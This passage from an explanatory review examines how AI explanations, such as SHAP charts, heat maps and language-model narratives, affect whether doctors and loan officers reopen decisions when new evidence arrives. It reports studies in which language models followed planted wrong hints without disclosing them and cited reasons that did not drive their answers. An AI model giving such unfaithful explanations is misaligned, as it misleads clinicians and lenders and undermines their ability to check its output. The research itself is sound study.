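# How AI explanations that justify earlier recommendations affect whether people revisit decisions

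## What counts as revisiting a decision that an AI tool recommended?

Doctors and lenders increasingly use AI tools that recommend a diagnosis, a treatment, or whether to approve a loan, and attach an explanation, meaning any account of why the tool recommends it. Developers add explanations so that people can check a recommendation before acting on it. But people in both fields often have to judge whether an earlier decision still holds when new facts arrive, such as a scan result or a loan applicant's missing document. Researchers have studied whether the AI's reasons make people more or less willing to reopen a decision at that point much less than whether the reasons persuaded them in the first place.

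*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses routine clinical and blood data to predict whether immunotherapy will keep a patient's advanced lung cancer under control. A favourable prediction works as a recommendation to treat. Next to it, the physician sees an explanation in the form of a chart showing how far each input, such as general fitness or liver metastases, pushed the prediction up or down. Suppose the physician decides to start the drug, and a scan two months later shows a larger tumour. The scan is new evidence against the treatment, but it isn't conclusive, because immune cells moving into a tumour can make it look bigger for a while.

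A loan application can follow the same four steps. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses credit models trained on 39,239 loans from the American lender LendingClub. When such a model gives an applicant a high probability of default, the lender can treat that as a recommendation to refuse the loan. The explanation lists the four inputs that counted most, which is roughly how American lenders give refused applicants their reasons. A loan officer refuses the loan, but the applicant might then return with proof that two late payments on the file belong to someone else with the same name.

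### Kinds of explanation

The charts and lists in these two cases are feature attributions, which score how much each input pushed the model's output up or down. SHAP, a common method, starts from a baseline output and divides the gap between that baseline and the output for this particular case among the inputs:

output = baseline + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

In an invented example, the baseline risk of default is 14% and this applicant's is 30%, so the contributions must add up to 16 points. Late payments might add nine points and a poor credit grade ten, while home ownership might subtract three. LIME, the other method most readers will encounter, slightly alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

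AI tools that read images usually explain their recommendations with a heat map, a coloured layer over an image such as an X-ray that marks the areas that most influenced the result. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a similar method for diabetic eye disease. The tool draws boxes around suspicious parts of the retina and ranks them by an evidence score. Heat maps and boxes show where to look but don't identify what is there. In one false alarm, two clinicians examined the same boxed regions, and one saw opacities in the eye's gel while the other saw cells from an inflammation.

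Some tools explain a recommendation by showing similar cases instead. A dermatology tool might show a new mole beside several earlier ones with known biopsy results. Others give a narrative explanation, which presents reasons in ordinary prose and now usually comes from a language model. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) includes an example about a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a malformed heart. The model chose low parathyroid hormone as the most likely finding and gave five reasons, including the facial features, the heart defect and the mother's substance use.

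Any of these can serve as a justification, which here means an explanation that argues for a recommendation already made. A justification may not reflect how the tool arrived at the recommendation. With a simple model it can, because the coefficients that explain a logistic regression's prediction are also what produce it. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, contrast this with neural networks, where a second method has to approximate what the network did. LIME's linear model is one such approximation, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an approximation may not truthfully explain the original model.

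Even approximate explanations can be very useful. Amann and colleagues describe a model that sorted high-risk from lower-risk patients on X-rays at Mount Sinai hospital in New York but failed elsewhere. It had picked up traces of the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive-care patients. An attribution method can show a developer this kind of error, whereas a fluent paragraph about the patient's lungs would have hidden it.

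Narratives are the least reliable in this respect, because a language model's prose need not match whatever produced its answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a false hint (such as "The correct answer is option B") to 100 medical exam questions. Three commercial models from 2025 chose the hinted wrong answer in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

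Bolla and colleagues deleted each fact the model had cited as a reason from the question, then asked again. In the newborn's case, removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not. Across six models and 150 questions, only 23.3% of the cited facts changed the answer when removed. This low figure probably overstates how often models cite facts they didn't use. If three findings are each enough for a diagnosis, deleting one will change nothing even when the model used all three. Bolla and colleagues also caution that they tested the models' outputs, not their inner workings. The results with planted hints are harder to explain away.

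In a lending study, Geng and colleagues found that language models copied a ranking of reasons almost perfectly when given one. When the models had to work out the reasons themselves, without worked examples, they named on average only 6% to 23% of the credit model's top four reasons. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would give about 17%.

All of these tests examined models, and none involved a doctor or loan officer making a decision. They are still relevant to how people respond to evidence that arrives later. If the late payments turn out to be somebody else's, an officer who knows that they supplied nine of the 16 points also knows that most of the case for refusal has gone, but an officer who was given an invented list of reasons may not notice that anything relevant has changed.

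### First response, revisiting and revision

A person's first response is what they decide on seeing the recommendation, before any further evidence. Revisiting means reopening a decision already made, and the person may well keep it. Revision means changing a decision or a stated belief after new evidence. An oncologist who orders a second scan and then continues the drug has revisited the decision without revising it. An oncologist who files the first scan unread and continues the drug has done neither. The prescription is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the oncologist revisited the decision.

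Several biases could keep people from properly revisiting a decision. One is anchoring, which means staying too close to a value or answer seen earlier. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's figure. On average they moved 51% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, a fraction that psychologists call the weight of advice. The paper treats this as anchoring on the AI, but the 51% alone does not establish a bias, because a pathologist who is as accurate as the AI should move about halfway. People can also anchor on their own first answer, which in this study counted for slightly more than the AI's.

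Confirmation bias is seeking, noticing or weighting evidence so that it favours what one already believes. An oncologist who attributes every larger tumour to immune cells would be showing this bias. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of examining the case oneself. For example, in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant breast cases, while the accuracy of advanced residents held steady.

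Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, whatever the reason. Prelaj and colleagues had ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other physicians judge ten patients each, before and after seeing an AI tool's prediction and its SHAP chart. Their accuracy in judging disease control rose from 57% to 65%, yet the specialists followed wrong advice 72.2% of the time and the others 63.6%. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that people frequently ignore accurate advice as well as relying too much on inaccurate advice.

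### Wrong together, wrong apart

Whether people take a second look depends a good deal on whether they disagree with the AI. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, sorts cases into four types, building on a grid from Jussupow and colleagues (2021). The AI either agrees with the physician ("confirmation") or disagrees ("conflict"), and it is either right ("true") or wrong ("false"). Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, split each type by what the physician did next and counted the cases in a study where 109 physicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles with help from an AI that gave explanations.

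| Situation | Physician at first | AI | Kept first diagnosis | Changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True confirmation | right | right | 795 (52.7%), right | 58 (3.8%), wrong |
| True conflict | wrong | right | 160 (10.6%), wrong | 199 (13.2%), right |
| False conflict | right | wrong | 82 (5.4%), right | 64 (4.2%), wrong |
| False confirmation | wrong | wrong | 131 (8.7%), wrong | 19 (1.3%), right |

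Overall the advice helped: wrong diagnoses fell from 509 to 413. For the 15 best physicians they rose, from 26 to 38.

The bottom row is the worrying one for anybody interested in revisiting. Physicians who had started out wrong kept their diagnosis in 45% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 87% when it agreed. It is tempting to conclude that agreement hardened the error. But the counts include no physicians who looked twice without any AI, and such physicians might have stuck to their diagnoses just as often. People also vary from one day to the next. At least two weeks passed between readings, which may account for some of the 58 cases in which a physician abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI shared. (Wies and colleagues suspect unrealistic explanations.)

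In Rosenbacke's own, smaller experiment, eleven physicians made 330 judgements about children's risk of recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with AI advice, then with a SHAP explanation. False confirmation made up two-thirds of all errors, compared with about a third in the melanoma data. Much of that difference must come from the design, since Rosenbacke set the AI to be wrong 40% of the time and the melanoma tool was wrong in about 20% of cases. Still, almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis once the AI had agreed with it.

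Kempt and Nagel have proposed that an AI could give the second opinion in medicine, with another human consulted only if the AI differs substantially from the first physician. Jongsma and Sand would ask for a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. *AI and XAI second opinion*, an article by Rosenbacke and three co-authors, objects that the dispute depends on how common false confirmation is. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, an error shared by the AI and the physician would prompt no further review.

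Rosenbacke concedes that the grid needs two clear options and a known right answer, and that medicine often has neither. Revisions are also hard to judge because the best available diagnosis on Monday can become untenable when lab results arrive on Thursday, even though the patient's illness hasn't changed. The fair way to judge a revision is therefore by what the evidence supported at the time.

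### When a decision ought to change

The usual standard for this is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form multiplies odds:

new odds = old odds × how much likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other

Suppose two possible diagnoses start at even odds, 1:1, and an AI tool that is right 80% of the time, whichever diagnosis is true, recommends the first. The tool is four times as likely to recommend the first diagnosis when it is true (0.8) as when the second is true (0.2), so the odds become 4:1 and the probability of the first diagnosis rises to 0.80. Then a test result comes back that is eight times as likely under the second diagnosis as under the first. The odds become 4:8, or 1:2, and the probability of the first diagnosis drops to 0.33, so the decision should change.

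If the result had been only twice as likely under the second diagnosis as under the first, the odds would be 4:2 in favor of the first, which would still have a probability of 0.67. The physician would be right to keep the first diagnosis but should be less confident in it. Someone who keeps a decision may therefore be reasoning well, and we can learn little from counting how many people changed their minds unless we know how strong the new evidence was.

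The order of the evidence doesn't change the final odds. If the test comes first, the odds go to 1:8 and then, after the tool's output, to 4:8 as before. But order can affect people's judgments. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews studies in which people gave too much weight to early evidence (primacy) and others in which they gave too much to late evidence (recency). A person could therefore hold on to an early AI recommendation too firmly or drop it too quickly.

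The arithmetic is valid only if the tool and the test are independent sources, which they aren't if the tool had already used the same blood sample. The explanation gets no separate weight because a person who treats the tool's reasons as extra support may be counting the same findings twice. Choosing the more likely diagnosis makes sense only when both mistakes would be about equally harmful. If missing the first disease would kill the patient and its treatment is mild, a physician could reasonably continue treating it at a probability of 0.33.

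A study can apply this standard only if participants receive evidence against their decision after making it. The physicians in Prelaj and colleagues' study gave their final answers while viewing the tool's output and received no later scan. The physicians in Rosenbacke's study received advice and then an explanation, but no new facts about the child. The readers in the melanoma study saw the same moles again. All three studies include a recommendation and an explanation but, like most research on AI advice, omit the fourth step, new evidence.

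## Why might a justification make a decision harder to reverse, or easier?

Psychologists and economists were studying that fourth step decades before AI tools gave advice. Most of their experiments included no recommendation, and participants often supplied the reasons themselves, so the results can only suggest how a doctor or loan officer would react to reasons written by an AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

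The simplest way for a justification to protect a decision is through a mistake in arithmetic. In the earlier example, the AI tool's recommendation put the first diagnosis at odds of 4:1, and a contrary test result then cut them to 4:8, a probability of 0.33. Now suppose the tool also writes a persuasive paragraph in favour of the first diagnosis. The paragraph uses the same findings as the recommendation and adds no information, but the physician treats it as evidence three times likelier under the first diagnosis than under the second:

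odds before the test = 4 × 3 = 12:1, a probability of 0.92

odds after the test = 12:8, a probability of 0.60

So the physician keeps a diagnosis that the evidence no longer favours. A test result would have to be more than 12 times as likely under the second diagnosis to change the physician's mind, when more than four times should have been enough. The physician made the mistake earlier, when reading the paragraph, and gives the test result exactly the right weight, so a colleague watching the physician respond to the test would see nothing wrong.

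A physician who ignored the paragraph but underrated the test could end up at the same number. *An Information-Theoretic Foundation for the Weighted Updating Model* (2016) describes a version of Bayes' rule that puts an exponent on each piece of evidence, so that values above 1 overcount it and values below 1 undercount it. Raising the recommendation's factor of 4 to the power of 1.79 gives 12, as in the double count. Leaving the 4 alone and raising the test's factor of 8 to the power of 0.47 gives about 2.7, and 4 divided by 2.7 is again roughly 3:2. Only a question asked before the test would distinguish the two physicians, since one would answer 0.92 and the other 0.80. (*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) includes a model of the second kind, in which people soften evidence that conflicts with their beliefs, among its candidates for how people update their views of an AI.)

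The factor of three is invented, and the calculation might overstate how much an inflated starting belief affects real people. *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference* notes that prior beliefs usually influence people's judgements less than Bayes' rule requires.

### Reasons that outlast their evidence

Belief perseverance means keeping a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, showed this in two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. Participants tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them they had done well or badly. The experimenters then admitted they had fixed these results in advance. Participants understood this, yet the false results still affected how they rated their own ability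 and how well they expected to do next time. Observers who had watched both the false feedback and the correction made the same mistake.

It is usually hard to say how far a challenge should shift a belief, but the standard here is fairly clear because a belief based entirely on invented evidence should return to where it started.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, suspected that explanations were part of the reason people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In their second experiment, 60 Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one a failure. For half the students, the successful firefighter had preferred risky choices on a questionnaire, and for the other half he had preferred cautious ones. Some students then wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. The experimenters told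 most of the students, including everyone who had written an explanation, that both cases were made up. Finally, all the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions.

Among students who received no correction, those who had read about the risky success expected good firefighters to make 42 percentage points more risky choices than bad ones. Those who had read about the cautious success expected good firefighters to make 39 points fewer, which put the gap between the two groups at 81 points. After the correction, the gap was 36 points among students who had written nothing and 68 among those who had written an explanation. Some of the belief survived the correction in both cases, but much more of it survived among students who had written an explanation.

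Each group had only ten students. Explaining had a significant effect on the three measures combined, but not on one of them taken alone. On that measure, students who had read about the risky success scored the same whether or not they had written an explanation.

Anderson and colleagues think that an explanation, once made, no longer depends on the facts that prompted it. Students wrote about a brave firefighter running into a burning building while a timid colleague stood by, or about a careful one weighing the risks while a rash colleague rushed in. Either story remains plausible after students learn that the two cases behind it were fictitious. In the first experiment, beliefs persisted more among students who had written down a general principle than among those who had only restated the details of the cases, but the second experiment did not clearly repeat this. If the pattern is real,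 people might be more likely to keep believing a narrative explanation of how a disease usually develops, after its evidence is discredited, than a feature attribution tied to one patient's blood results.

Some perseverance may be reasonable because, as Anderson and colleagues concede, a bad example can draw attention to a real causal mechanism or remind people of good evidence they already had. But each student read randomly assigned cases, and the two halves ended up with opposite beliefs, which can't both be right.

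In the firefighter experiments, students received no recommendation and wrote their own justifications before the evidence was discredited, whereas an AI tool supplies both the recommendation and the justification. Davies (1997), in *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, compared people who wrote explanations of an outcome with people who read ready-made ones. After Davies discredited the outcome, belief in it persisted more among the writers, even when participants judged the ready-made explanations to be better. The writers also came up with fewer opposing reasons. A physician who only reads an AI tool's justification should therefore be easier to persuade to change a decision than one who has written their own.

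The tool's paragraph can still do harm. Anderson and New suggest in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance* that belief may depend on which causal arguments come to mind more readily, and the paragraph supplies arguments for only one diagnosis. People can also come to treat someone else's choice as their own. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, describe a 2005 experiment in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters sometimes presented the other face as their pick. Participants often failed to notice and readily explained why they had preferred it. A physician who accepts a recommendation and then writes the reasons for it into the patient's notes may be doing something similar, which would make them more like Davies's writers than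 the readers.

### When the latest evidence wins

Belief perseverance suggests that early information sticks. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a belief-adjustment model that often implies the opposite. Its updating rule is:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the evidence − reference point)

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes a variant for judging a single claim, in which belief runs from 0 to 1, the strength of evidence runs from −1 to 1, and the reference point is 0. The weight given to evidence against the claim equals the old belief, and the weight given to evidence for it equals 1 minus the old belief. A strong belief therefore falls more than a weak one after the same opposing evidence. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) calls this a contrast or surprise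 effect.

Suppose a physician's belief in the first diagnosis starts at 0.50, and a recommendation supports that diagnosis with a strength of 0.6. The recommendation raises belief by 0.50 × 0.6, to 0.80. A contrary test of equal strength then lowers it by 0.80 × 0.6, to 0.32. If the test comes first, belief falls to 0.20 and the recommendation then raises it to 0.68. The last item therefore decides which diagnosis the physician favors, whereas under Bayes' rule the order would not matter.

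In this model, a justification does little to preserve the first diagnosis. If it has a strength of 0.5, it raises the physician's belief in the diagnosis from 0.80 to 0.90, but the test then lowers that belief to 0.36. Even if the physician were completely certain before the test, their belief would fall to 0.40. The double-counting physician, by contrast, ended at 0.60 and kept the diagnosis.

A weak justification might even reduce people's confidence in a recommendation. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a later version of the model in which people expect an argument to reach some minimum strength, and an argument for a claim can lower their belief in it if it falls short. A physician who expected a strong case from the tool and got a weak one would then be less sure of the diagnosis than if the tool had given no reasons.

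Experiments support the basic prediction, at least when people see mixed evidence one piece at a time. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that people gave later evidence too much weight when the pieces conflicted, and that this effect grew with the amount of conflict and persisted despite training.

People may hold on to beliefs they are confident in and be swayed by the latest evidence when they are unsure. If so, a justification that made a physician more confident would matter more than it does in this model.

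### Defending one's own decision

Whether a person cares about having been right matters a great deal in research on escalation of commitment, which means putting more money or effort into a course of action that is going badly. In a 1976 experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw found that people responsible for a failing investment put more money into it than people who had not made the original choice. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) explain in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* that researchers compare these two groups because there is usually no way to say how much more money a struggling project should get.

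Staw's explanation is self-justification, in which people persist because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. A rival explanation comes from prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks when they see themselves as facing a loss. The person who made the investment has already lost money and may gamble to recover it, while a newcomer has lost nothing and so judges the project more coolly. Both explanations predict that people responsible for the original investment will invest more, so Staw's comparison can't distinguish between them. Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, points out that some alternatives to self-justification are meant to replace it and others to work alongside it.

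Schultze and colleagues came closer to separating self-justification from a taste for gambling by studying how people handle information after a failure. Across three experiments, people responsible for the failure did not avoid unwelcome information, but they favoured information that supported reinvestment when they evaluated what they had found. This bias explained part of the extra money they put in. It fits self-justification better than a taste for gambling, although Schultze and colleagues think it could also come from preferring what one has chosen. An oncologist with this bias would open the new scan promptly and then find reasons to doubt it.

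Later tests of Staw's original result have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

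There are similar doubts about the remedies. Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) compared several and found that three worked best: making failure less threatening, setting minimum targets in advance, and judging people on how they decided instead of on how things turned out. Two later experiments, with materials as close as possible to the original, found that judging people on how they decided had no effect. In a working organisation, Dunegan found support, under some conditions, for having someone else make the later decision, but none for lowering the risk of failure.

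These experiments included an earlier decision and later bad news, but no AI recommendation or justification. It isn't clear whether a justification would make a decision harder or easier to reverse. It gives the physician a ready-made defence of the original decision, but it also lets them blame the AI, which leaves them with less need to defend that decision.

Eyster, Li and Ridout turned the idea of defending a past choice into a formal model. In Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, a person makes a choice, learns how things stand, and then makes a second choice while also adopting a "rationale", a set of preferences or beliefs that they could reasonably hold. They try to maximise:

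(1 − γ) × actual benefit + γ × (benefit under the rationale − best possible benefit under the rationale)

γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about having been right. The second bracketed term is zero when the rationale makes everything they did look correct, and negative otherwise.

Eyster and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who has paid $100 for a ticket to a basketball game. The game is worth 180 to him, but driving there through a snowstorm would cost him 200. If he stays home, his payoff is −100, and no rationale can make buying the ticket look right. If he goes, his payoff is −120. But if he persuades himself that the game is worth at least 300, both buying the ticket and driving through the snow look correct, and the second bracket becomes zero. His total is then (1 − γ) × −120, which is better than −100 whenever γ is greater than one sixth. If the ticket had been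 free, he would have stayed home.

The result depends on which rationales are available. Eyster and colleagues also consider a case where the game is replaced with a financial option that would lose Bob another $20 if he used it. He lets it expire, because nobody can pretend to prefer less money. An AI tool's justification could therefore make a decision harder to reverse by giving the physician a new rationale, such as that tumours like this one often swell before they shrink. It could also make reversal easier if the rationale makes every course of action look equally good, because the person then has nothing left to rationalise and does what is best. Eyster and colleagues also suggest that people remember more easily how things looked beforehand when the risks were objective. On this view, if a tool had given the drug's failure rate at the outset as three patients in ten, stopping the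 drug might be easier to accept.

The theory also predicts that people who must state a belief before seeing new evidence will give that evidence too little weight, compared with people who state a belief only afterwards. This is awkward for researchers, because they would also ask for an earlier belief to detect double counting.

### Reasons that people can check

With a stated reason, people also know what to check. In the earlier loan example, removing the late payments that belonged to someone else lowers the applicant's estimated default risk from 30% to roughly 21%, so a lender that refuses loans when the risk is above 25% should now approve this one. The new figure is rough because correcting one input can change how much the others contribute, so the officer should run the model again. An officer who had seen only the 30% would have had much less idea whether the applicant's letter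 mattered.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only so far as they let people verify the recommendation. In its example, an AI says that a maze has a way through and highlights the path, which a person can trace in seconds but might take much longer to find unaided. Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. A list of influential inputs, for instance, describes how a model reached its output but doesn't show that the output is right. Such a list can feed confirmation bias when it agrees with people's intuitions, and they may explain away any disagreement.

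Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they thought the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, including one on lending and one on sepsis treatment, no explanation clearly produced such a gain. The match is striking, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification. The experiments also measured decisions people made while they could see the recommendation and explanation, and didn't show them contrary evidence afterwards.

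Later evidence could make a reason more useful than it was at first. A loan officer can't verify a prediction that an applicant will default, however many reasons the AI gives. But if one of those reasons is a record of late payments, the officer can check a month later whether the payments were the applicant's. This is the best argument that explanations make decisions easier to reverse, and the experiments in Fok and Weld's list didn't test it.

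However, refuting one reason for a recommendation doesn't necessarily refute the recommendation. Similarly, Fok and Weld point out that a maze may still have an exit even if the highlighted path runs through a wall. They also consider it largely irrelevant whether an explanation reflects how the model worked. That is defensible for a first decision but less so for revisiting one. Most of the facts that language models cited in Bolla and colleagues' test made no difference to the answer when removed. If an AI tool cites late payments but its output never depended on them, correcting them doesn't change its recommendation, and an officer who approves the loan because of the correction may be reversing the decision too easily.

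### How to tell these accounts apart

Suppose a group of physicians all receive the same recommendation, and some also read a justification that adds no information. Later, they all see evidence of known strength against the recommendation.

| Account | Expected effect of the justification | Must the person have produced the reasons? | Result that would support the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double counting | Higher confidence before the test, then a normal response to it | No | Confidence is already too high before the test |
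| Belief perseverance | Belief outlasts its evidence | No, but their own reasons last longer | Readers stay more confident even after learning that the tool's output was random |
| Belief-adjustment model | Very little once the test has come in | No | Swapping the order of test and recommendation changes the diagnosis |
| Self-justification | A defence of the decision, or someone to blame | No, but they must feel responsible for the decision | Those who made the decision discount the test, even with nothing to win back |
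| Prospect theory | None, unless it changes what counts as a loss | No | People persist only when stopping means accepting a loss |
| Ex post rationalization | Persistence, if it supplies a believable rationale | No, but they must have had a choice | Persistence disappears if they had no alternative at the start |
| Verification | Easier reversal when the test refutes a stated reason | No | A test that refutes a stated reason moves people more than an equally strong one that doesn't |

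Handing some cases to a second physician before the test result arrives would be especially useful for finding the cause. If the second physician reads the same file and justification and is just as reluctant to change the diagnosis, the cause is probably something about how physicians read the material, such as double counting evidence. If only the first physician is reluctant, the cause is more likely to be responsibility for the decision, and a better-written explanation may not help much.

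## How do explanations change the first response to medical AI advice?

If a justification makes physicians too sure of a recommendation, it does so before any test result arrives. Clinical researchers have run many experiments on this first response. In the experiments below, participants received a recommendation and at least some also received an explanation, but none received contrary evidence afterwards. The results can therefore show how often an explanation leads people into a wrong decision, but not how long they would stick to it.

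Responses to right and wrong recommendations need to be analyzed separately. If an explanation made people do whatever the AI recommended, their average accuracy would rise as long as the AI was more accurate than they were, but the average wouldn't show that they had stopped checking the recommendations.

### Persuading laypeople

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether the mole in each one was a melanoma. Participants judged every photograph twice, once with an AI's help and once without. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and its stated confidence. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a narrative explanation from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI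 model that could read images. (*Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.)

With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each group.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
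| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Narrative explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Adding an explanation increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm from wrong advice, and the narrative had the largest effect on both. The increase in harm with the narrative, compared with the prediction alone, was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the differences in overall accuracy were not.

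The overall figures depend on how often the AI is right. If the other two columns stayed the same at any error rate, the narrative would beat the bare prediction whenever

4.8 × share of right advice > 6.5 × share of wrong advice

which is true once the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the narrative for almost any tool worth using, even though it misleads more people in the cases where the tool is wrong. (The real threshold could be different, since people might learn to distrust a tool that was wrong 40% of the time.)

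Participants didn't seem to respond to the quality of the reasons. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, the narrative's advantage over heat maps and similar images was most noticeable among explanations the dermatologists had rated poor.

The narratives tended to cite real but ambiguous signs of disease and rarely invented them. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the narrative pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. A layperson could see this in the photograph and feel that they had checked the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more cautious narrative might have done less damage.

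### Are physicians harder to mislead?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: typing up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without help, the physicians' first-listed diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a narrative raised it by 17.7. An MIT news article by Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes clinicians as performing best with the prediction alone. But the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out.

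Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, regardless of the explanation that came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. In Zewe's article, Xu suggests that clinicians start from their own diagnosis and use their training to judge the AI's advice.

That may be so, but accuracy is a poor test of it in this experiment. Physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had much less room to fall than that of laypeople, who were right about 70% of the time. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing the score.

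Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they got cases right only when the AI was right. This definition includes a physician who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but still gets the case wrong. Less skilled people would therefore look more deferential even if they ignored the AI just as often. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential laypeople were less accurate than others before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%).

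Evidence from other studies is mixed. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. They also cite a radiology study in which specialists sometimes followed bad advice but rejected it considerably more often than non-specialists did. So expertise in the task probably protects people from bad recommendations. It is less clear whether it also protects them from a persuasive explanation of a bad recommendation, because the physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment started from such a low level.

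### Reasons that should give an error away

According to the verification account, a stated reason helps people because they can check it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran what should have been an easy test of this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician judged two cases alone and then six with an AI's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

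One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, but not the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that her team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious errors and disregard the predictions.

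The heat maps explaining the AI's predictions mostly didn't change how clinicians first responded to them. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without the AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have. The difference of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding) has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps could have helped a little or done slight harm, but they clearly didn't reverse the loss in accuracy. With the standard model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 with them.

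This is probably because a clinician who sees coloured ribs still has to work out that the model is using the patient's age, and that age alone doesn't show that the patient has pneumonia. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would have been much easier to reject.

Written reasons are therefore a fairer test, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared several kinds. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis. A control group worked alone. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

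- a short answer of about 63 words, with little or no reasoning
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification
- a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis, which Spitzer and colleagues call a chain of thought.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step argument were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who read the short answer. Neither the list nor the short answer significantly improved accuracy over working alone.

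Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step argument did best because radiologists could see where the reasoning failed. To examine this, they counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's first choice.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
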